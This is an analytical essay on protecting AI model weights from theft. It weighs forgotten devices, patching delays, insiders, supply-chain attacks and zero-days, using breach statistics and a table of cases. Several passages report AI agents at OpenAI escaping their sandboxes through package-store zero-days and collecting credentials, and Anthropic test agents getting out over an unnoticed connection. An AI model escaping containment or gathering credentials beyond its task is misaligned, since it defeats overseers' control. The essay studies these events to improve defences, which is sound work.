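OpenAI described its own plans in a technical report published on 26 August 2026, after the Hugging Face intrusion. It is restricting outgoing connections from its research clusters to a short list of approved destinations, and will monitor those connections for signs of data theft and unusual volumes of traffic. It is also adding automated programs that regularly test whether the controls work, much as RAND recommended for SL4.

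Model weights are so large that an alarm on the volume of outgoing data could detect their theft long before it was complete. But somebody has to act on the alarm, and when OpenAI's staff received a warning about their agents in June, they let the run continue. If weights were being stolen at one megabyte a second, staff would have weeks to correct such a mistake, compared with a few hours over an open gigabit link.

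The SL5 draft has no legal force. Thiergart and colleagues thank OpenAI's chief information security officer and Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, among others, for their help, but note that the people they thank do not necessarily endorse everything in the draft. Even so, companies whose security staff helped write a standard will find it harder to argue later that its requirements are unrealistic.

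### The record of thefts

Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed theft of model weights as of December 2025, and OpenAI reported none in its account of the 2026 breakout. The known losses are leaks, such as those of the Meta and Mistral models, which were discovered because somebody published the files.

A state that stole weights for its own use would have strong reason to keep the theft secret. Many of the national security experts who spoke to RAND said that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew about had never become public. Such intruders also tend to stay in a network for years before being discovered. The public record is therefore a poor guide to espionage, though it is fairly good for leaks.

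However, the silence does not show that secret thefts have occurred, and some rivals may not need to steal the weights. They can ask a model many questions through its public service and train their own model on the answers, a method called distillation. The copy may be less capable than the original, but making it requires no access to the developer's network, so neither a complete inventory nor a limit on the enclave's outgoing data would prevent it.

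## Whether the industrial and military cases carry over to AI developers

No confirmed theft of weights from a guarded network has been publicly reported, so people who worry about neglected devices argue by analogy from power stations, armed forces and ordinary companies to AI developers. The analogy could fail at any of the argument's four premises. The table compares the main cases. Its last column is based on a hypothetical inventory that lists every device and connection on the organisation's own networks and that the right people read.

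| Case | Device or path | Known or forgotten? | Patch available? | What crossed | Would a complete inventory have prevented it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davis-Besse, 2003 | Consultant's data line, unpatched server | Plant engineers did not know the line | Yes | Malware in | Probably |
| agent.btz, 2008 | Flash drives | Known | Not reported | Malware in | No |
| Stuxnet, found 2010 | Probably removable drives | Known | No | Malware in | No |
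| NSA developer, 2010–15 | Home computer | Unknown to the agency | Does not apply | Secrets out | No |
| South Korea, 2016 | Connector left after maintenance | Apparently forgotten | Does not apply | Malware in, data out | Probably |
| Gundremmingen, found 2016 | Display computer, USB drives | Known | Yes, for one worm | Malware in | No |
| JPL, 2018 | Unauthorised small computer | Unknown | Yes, on one system | Data out | Perhaps |
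| TSMC, 2018 | New tool, unpatched machines | Known | Yes | Malware in | No |
| GoldenJackal, found 2019 | USB drives | Probably known | Not reported | Malware in, data out | No |
| LastPass, 2022 | Engineer's home computer | Outside the company's control | Yes | Data out | No |
| USS Manchester, 2023 | Hidden satellite dish | Unknown to the commander | Does not apply | No compromise reported | Probably |
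| Microsoft, 2023 | Old test account and application | Neglected | Does not apply | Email out | Only if it covered accounts and permissions |
| Poland, 2025 | Controller with a mobile modem | Known, but not all it could reach | Does not apply | Commands in | Only if it recorded what the controller could reach |
| OpenAI laptops, 2026 | Company laptops | Known | New settings not yet installed | Credentials out | No |
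| OpenAI sandboxes, 2026 | Package store | Known | No | Agents out | No |
| Anthropic tests, 2026 | Open internet connection | Unknown | Does not apply | Agents out | Probably, if it covered the partner's environments |

An inventory might have prevented five of the 16 cases, and two more if it had also recorded what a device or an account could reach. In the other nine, the defenders already knew about the equipment or it was in an employee's home. The sample includes only cases that somebody found worth publishing, so these counts don't show how often an inventory would help in general.

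### Premise 1: the cases nobody hears about

The first premise is that networks declared isolated often have uncounted connections. Published cases are poor evidence for "often", because a satellite dish on a warship attracts more attention than a stolen password. Suppose 900 of 1,000 break-ins began with a stolen password and 100 with a strange device, and that 1 percent of the password cases and 9 percent of the device cases became public. That would be nine of each, so strange devices would account for half of the published cases but only a tenth of the break-ins.

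Other gaps in the record have the opposite effect. Fewer than 10 percent of industrial networks worldwide have monitoring, according to SecureWorld's *OT/ICS Report*. In 2025, 30 percent of the cases that Dragos responded to began with a hunch that something was wrong, and in most of these nobody had recorded the data needed to confirm an attack. Owners who cannot confirm an attack have little to publish, and they are least likely to have records from devices they have forgotten.

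Surveys avoid some of this bias because they also ask people whose incidents never reached the news, but respondents often do not know whether they had an incident. In a survey of industrial security staff by the SANS Institute (2021), an American organisation that trains security specialists, 48 percent did not know whether they had suffered one in the past year. Security Magazine reported that the figure was 35 percent a year later.

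Two surveys from 2025 also differ on how common incidents are. *State of ICS/OT Security 2025* (Christopher, 2025), a SANS survey of 330 professionals, found that 22 percent had had an incident in their industrial systems in the past year. *New Report from OPSWAT and SANS Institute*, a press release about a different survey, put the share above 50 percent. OPSWAT sells security products, which may have influenced its figure, but the gap may also come from differences in who answered and what they counted as an incident.

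The most useful survey figure for the first premise comes from Christopher, who found that 31 percent of respondents had either no formal central inventory of the remote access points into their industrial systems or no inventory of them at all. These respondents could not easily say how many such access points they had. The figure suggests that the conditions for overlooking a connection are common, but it does not show that respondents had overlooked any, and many of their networks were probably never meant to be isolated.

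Selection therefore weakens the strong conclusion, that forgotten devices are the main weak point, much more than the modest one. The cases show that such connections occur in places where people took isolation seriously, which is enough for the modest conclusion. They don't provide the rates needed to rank forgotten devices against other weak points. Better statistics would require companies to share incidents they now keep private. The leaders surveyed for *AI Security Priorities* ranked systems for sharing such reports as the second most important area for progress in AI security.

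### Premise 2: how intruders usually get in

The best available base rates come from companies that investigate break-ins or collect other investigators' records. *M-Trends 2026* (2026) draws on more than 500,000 hours of incident response in 2025 by Mandiant, a security company owned by Google. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) covers more than 22,000 confirmed breaches from November 2024 to October 2025, with data from almost a hundred contributors.

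| How intruders first got in | Mandiant, all industries | Verizon, 20,023 breaches | Verizon, manufacturing (2,713 breaches) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploiting a flaw | 32% | 31% | 38% |
| Phishing, mainly by email | 6% | 16% | 13% |
| Stolen credentials | 9% | 13% | 11% |

Mandiant's percentages cover only the investigations in which it could identify the first step. Another 11 percent of those began with voice phishing, in which a caller talks an employee into giving access, and 10 percent with access that another group of intruders had already gained. Verizon's sample for the first two rows is not neutral either, because this year it collected more data in bulk on large extortion and espionage campaigns. A campaign that hits many victims through a single flaw would raise the share of exploited flaws.

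Exploited flaws come first everywhere, but the top row gives only limited support to the argument about neglected devices. The category includes zero-days as well as flaws with patches, and devices that staff check every day as well as devices they have forgotten. The three flaws that Mandiant encountered most often in 2025 were all zero-days at first. They affected servers running SAP, Oracle and Microsoft SharePoint software. Companies use this software for their finances, operations and internal documents, so they are unlikely to forget the servers that run it.

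Attackers can exploit the same flaw both as a zero-day and, after a patch is released, on systems that haven't installed it. Google saw at least four groups that had probably exploited the SAP flaw before the patch came out, and six more that exploited it afterwards. For SharePoint, the figures were at least two before and three after. Prompt patching would therefore have kept out most of these groups, but not the earliest ones.

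The second premise is that organisations lose track of devices, which then go unpatched. The most serious objection is that the devices they do keep track of go unpatched too. Verizon examined scans from more than 13,000 organisations for flaws that CISA lists as known to be exploited by attackers. Organisations had completely fixed only 26 percent of the listed flaws found on their systems, down from 38 percent a year earlier, and had fixed another 58 percent on some machines but not on others. The median time to a complete fix was 43 days.

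A scanner had found the machines with these flaws, so the delay can't be explained by organisations not knowing the machines existed. Verizon attributes it to organisations having more to patch than they can manage. The median organisation had 16 listed flaws to deal with, up from 11 the year before. If such an organisation found another hundred forgotten devices, it might just add them to the queue.

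The counterargument is that some kinds of device are left out of the queue altogether. Mandiant reports that firewalls, routers and similar equipment often run for long periods without a restart, are patched late, and may be left out of vulnerability management. It also found that owners often lacked inventories of them. The equipment keeps few logs, so investigators may be unable to tell whether an intruder was there. If so, the statistics probably understate the role of such devices, because a break-in is not counted under any route if its first step can't be identified.

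Old flaws also remain useful to attackers. Among the listed flaws still being exploited, Verizon found that attackers tried nearly half almost every day. Of those, 80 percent dated from before 2024. These figures measure attempts, many of which must fail, but attackers would hardly keep trying if they never found an unpatched machine.

By a rough calculation, edge devices are far from the main way attackers get in. SecurityWeek quotes the 2025 edition of Verizon's report, in which edge devices and virtual private networks (VPNs, which let staff connect from outside) made up 22 percent of the targets of exploited flaws, up from 3 percent a year earlier. Exploited flaws were the first step in 20 percent of that edition's breaches. If the 22 percent share also applies to those breaches, about 4 percent of all breaches began with an exploited edge device or VPN, and only some of those would have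 been old or forgotten.

Drives and visiting laptops matter more in industry than these general figures suggest. In the 2022 SANS survey, 37 percent of respondents named removable media as a way in, just behind the 41 percent who named a break-in to the office network. In the 2025 survey with OPSWAT, 58 percent named the office network, 33 percent named devices reachable from the internet, and 27 percent named transient devices, which staff connect only temporarily. Respondents could evidently choose more than one answer. Such shares can also come from small samples. For example, 22 percent of Christopher's 330 respondents is about 73 people, and half of those reported unauthorised access from outside.

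The second premise is therefore true but explains less than it seems to. Lost devices go unpatched, but so do many devices that appear on every list. A developer that found every forgotten device would still have most of its patching to do, which weakens the strong conclusion but barely affects the modest one.

### Premise 3: one device and two terabytes

Something harmful entered the network in all five industrial cases (Davis-Besse, Natanz, Gundremmingen, TSMC and the Polish heating plant), and none of the owners reported that data had left. A worm can do damage as soon as it arrives, but a thief who wants model weights has to find a very large file, read it and get it out, so controlling one neglected device may help the thief very little.

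A developer can put several obstacles in a thief's way. If it encrypts the stored weights, the thief also needs the key. If the machines that decrypt the weights run only code the developer has signed, the thief cannot simply start a copying program on them. A limit on outgoing data stretches the theft over months or years. If a thief had an even chance of getting past each of these three obstacles, independently of the others, one attempt in eight would succeed.

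In practice the obstacles are rarely so independent, because an administrator's login may get a thief past more than one of them, and a small device can supply that login. Mandiant describes a Chinese espionage group that broke into companies through their VPN equipment, which stored working credentials in its settings. The group used these credentials to log in as a legitimate user and move further into the network. At one victim it reached a backup system and copied the database that held the passwords for the victim's most powerful accounts. It could then extract the passwords on its own computers, where the victim could not detect this.

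That database was probably tiny compared with a model, but the VPN equipment only had to lead the group to credentials for machines that could carry terabytes. Another Chinese group, which targeted telecoms companies, collected passwords from unencrypted traffic passing through network equipment it controlled.

Attackers used stolen credentials at some point in 39 percent of the breaches Verizon studied, but as the first step in only 13 percent, so credentials more often help extend a break-in than begin one. Mandiant also found that intruders who gain a foothold increasingly pass it to a second group that does more damage, sometimes within 30 seconds. A company that treats an infection on a minor device as low priority may therefore have very little time to reconsider before the second group takes over.

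A spy can also have enough time to copy a model. The espionage cases that Mandiant investigated in 2025 went undetected for a median of 122 days. That is more than five times as long as it would take to copy a two-terabyte model at one megabyte a second, but far too short to copy it under RAND's stricter limits.

Stolen credentials cannot raise a limit that is built into hardware or create a link to a machine that has none. An attacker who controlled one device could therefore seldom steal weights from an enclave built to the SL5 standard, unless the device offered a way around the limit. But that standard is still a draft, and Thiergart estimated in 2025 that most leading developers were at about SL2, which includes neither signed code in sealed enclaves nor a physical limit on outgoing data.

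This objection is the only one so far that threatens the modest conclusion as well as the strong one. If no single device could help a thief towards the weights, forgotten devices would hardly be a weak point. For now, a single device could help at developers whose networks resemble those of other companies, but this will become less true as they build better enclaves. It also matters whether the threat is an outside thief or a model already running inside, which needs no way in. The agents at OpenAI showed that they could collect credentials for themselves.

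### Premise 4: new machines in ordinary companies

A cluster of AI chips is very different from a refinery. Its owner buys thousands of nearly identical machines at once and replaces them after a few years, so the cluster is unlikely to contain a computer from 2003. Christopher notes that many industrial systems last for decades. Uniform machines are also easier to patch, because one tested update suits them all, and easier to count, because anything different stands out.

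The objection is right that lessons about old equipment, such as those involving Windows XP and manufacturers that no longer exist, mostly do not carry over to the machines that run models. But old age caused few of the failures in the table. A plant's engineers did not know about a data line, a maintenance worker left a connector behind, and a company kept a test account with too many permissions, all of which can also happen at a new company.

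The SANS Institute observed that in many of the most disruptive industrial incidents of 2025, attackers attacked the systems that manage logins and virtual machines and never tampered directly with the controllers that run physical equipment. AI developers depend on the same kinds of system.

Fast growth makes it harder to keep records. If a developer adds 10,000 machines a year at a steady pace, and each takes two weeks to appear in the inventory, about 385 machines would be running without an entry at any moment. A plant that replaces ten controllers a year, with the same delay, would have every controller recorded about two-thirds of the time. Short-lived experiments also make records harder to keep, since a virtual machine may be created and deleted before anyone records it.

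Many developers also rent data centres or cloud services, which divides responsibility between companies. These services can be badly maintained even when no old machinery is involved. In Verizon's data on suppliers' cloud environments, fixing half of the weak passwords and excessive permissions took almost eight months. In a separate set of data, 37 percent of organisations had an administrator's account on rented infrastructure with the second login check switched off. These figures cover businesses in general, and a leading AI developer may do better.

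Contractors also bring in their own equipment and connections, such as the unnoticed internet connection in the test environments that Irregular built for Anthropic.

Most servers contain a second, much smaller computer called a baseboard management controller. It has its own processor and software, and often its own network port. Staff can use it to restart the server or reinstall its software remotely, even when the server is switched off. A cluster of 10,000 servers may contain 10,000 of these additional computers. A monitoring program on a server's main operating system may collect little information about them, so a developer could list every server correctly and still leave out a network that can control all of those servers.

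If all the controllers run the same software, one flaw affects all of them, and patching them may mean interrupting training. The evidence that attackers would choose this route to model weights is indirect. None of the 16 cases began with such a controller, but the VPN intruders Mandiant described went on to take over equipment for managing virtual machines, from which they could survey the rest of the network. Mandiant also expects attackers to do more of their work on devices that cannot run ordinary security software.

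The built-in software of other components may be no better. Sella Nevo, whose team at RAND wrote the study of weight security, said in an interview that the software inside AI chips usually goes unaudited, unlike the software in much other hardware (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024, *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*). The interview is more than two years old, and chipmakers may have improved since.

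**Cooling and power controls.** The pumps, chillers, switchgear and backup generators in a cluster's building run on the same sort of controllers that a factory uses. These controllers can also outlast the cluster's chips. If a developer replaces its chips every four years and the cooling controls every 20, five generations of chips will depend on the same controls. A new cluster can therefore depend on old industrial equipment, which removes most of the contrast with an old plant.

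Christopher's survey indicates how well owners look after such equipment, though it covers industry in general rather than data centres. Sixty percent of respondents named a lack of staff, time or money as an obstacle to secure remote access, and 46 percent named old systems that do not work with the new protections. For each of the more advanced protections, such as recording what a remote user does, at most 13 percent had installed it everywhere.

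An intruder who controls the cooling could sabotage a training run by overheating the cluster, but that alone would not expose the weights. The controls matter for theft only if they share a network with machines that hold the weights, or with staff who can access them. The heating contractor's access created this kind of connection at Target. For a developer with a few hundred controllers, checking for such connections is much easier than replacing the controllers.

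On the whole, an AI developer has more in common with Microsoft, LastPass or JPL than with a nuclear plant, so those three cases carry over best. The fourth premise holds if it means that developers lose track of accounts, permissions, suppliers and building equipment, but not if it means that their most important computers are old. The modest conclusion does not depend on old computers, but any version of the strong conclusion in which legacy machines are to blame loses most of its support.

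### Rival candidates for the main weak point

Even if all four premises were always true, something else might still matter more. There are four serious candidates, and each is a problem only for the strong conclusion.

An employee who is authorized to read the weights does not need a forgotten device to steal them. Nevo doubted that the head of any leading AI company could name 50 employees who each had at least a 98 percent chance of not stealing the weights. At 98 percent each, the chance that at least one of the 50 would leak them is 1 − 0.98^50, or about 64 percent. The 98 percent figure is a guess, and the result depends heavily on it. At 99.9 percent each, the chance of a leak is about 5 percent.

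Insiders were behind 6 percent of the break-ins in Mandiant's data. Most were North Koreans who had obtained remote technical jobs under false or stolen identities, mainly to earn money for their government. Verizon found internal actors in 12 percent of breaches, but many of those were mistakes. These shares are low, but they may be higher at AI developers, because few ordinary companies own a single file worth hundreds of millions of dollars. The leak of Mistral's model, one of the few known losses of weights, apparently came from someone whose employer had a legitimate copy.

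In the SolarWinds supply-chain attack, which began in 2019, a group that Western governments link to Russian intelligence hid a back door in an update to widely used network management software. About 18,000 organisations installed it. The attackers then picked more than 200 of them for closer attention, including Microsoft and the Pentagon, and went unnoticed for an estimated 14 months, according to Nevo's account in Rodriguez and Harris. The victims had listed and approved the software and kept it up to date, so better inventories and faster patching would not have protected them.

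Estimates of how common such attacks are depend on the definition. Verizon found that third parties played a part in 48 percent of breaches, up from 30 percent a year earlier. That figure includes cases where the third party's only role was to sell a flawed product, so it overlaps with the figure for exploited flaws. Mandiant counts only intruders who used one organisation's accounts or equipment to reach another, and its figure is 5 percent.

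Stolen credentials are the first step in more of the breaches Verizon studied than exploited flaws are, and they work even on a perfectly maintained network because a thief with an engineer's login looks like the engineer. This is a good reason to rank credentials above devices as a weak point, but the two are hard to separate. At LastPass, the thief got the login from a neglected home computer, so investigators could reasonably classify that theft as a credential failure or a device failure.

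OpenAI's agents reached the internet through zero-day flaws in a package store that the company had chosen and was maintaining. Mandiant's list of the most exploited flaws also suggests that zero-days in approved services are a risk. Nevo said that machine learning software is "shockingly insecure", even by the standards of other software, because the industry is in such a hurry, and that some of its essential components come with a warning that they are not meant for secure environments.

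States can also collect zero-days in ways that ordinary criminals can't. Nevo described Chinese rules under which researchers and companies with a presence in the country must report the flaws they find to the government, which passes them to its own hackers. AI models that can find such flaws themselves, as OpenAI's did, will make zero-days more common on both sides.

Unreported flaws in services are probably the strongest rival to forgotten devices as the main weak point at AI developers, since they account for the most serious breakout there so far. An inventory helps somewhat by showing which services can reach the weights or the internet, so that engineers can remove those they do not need. It does not show which of the remaining services contains an unreported flaw.
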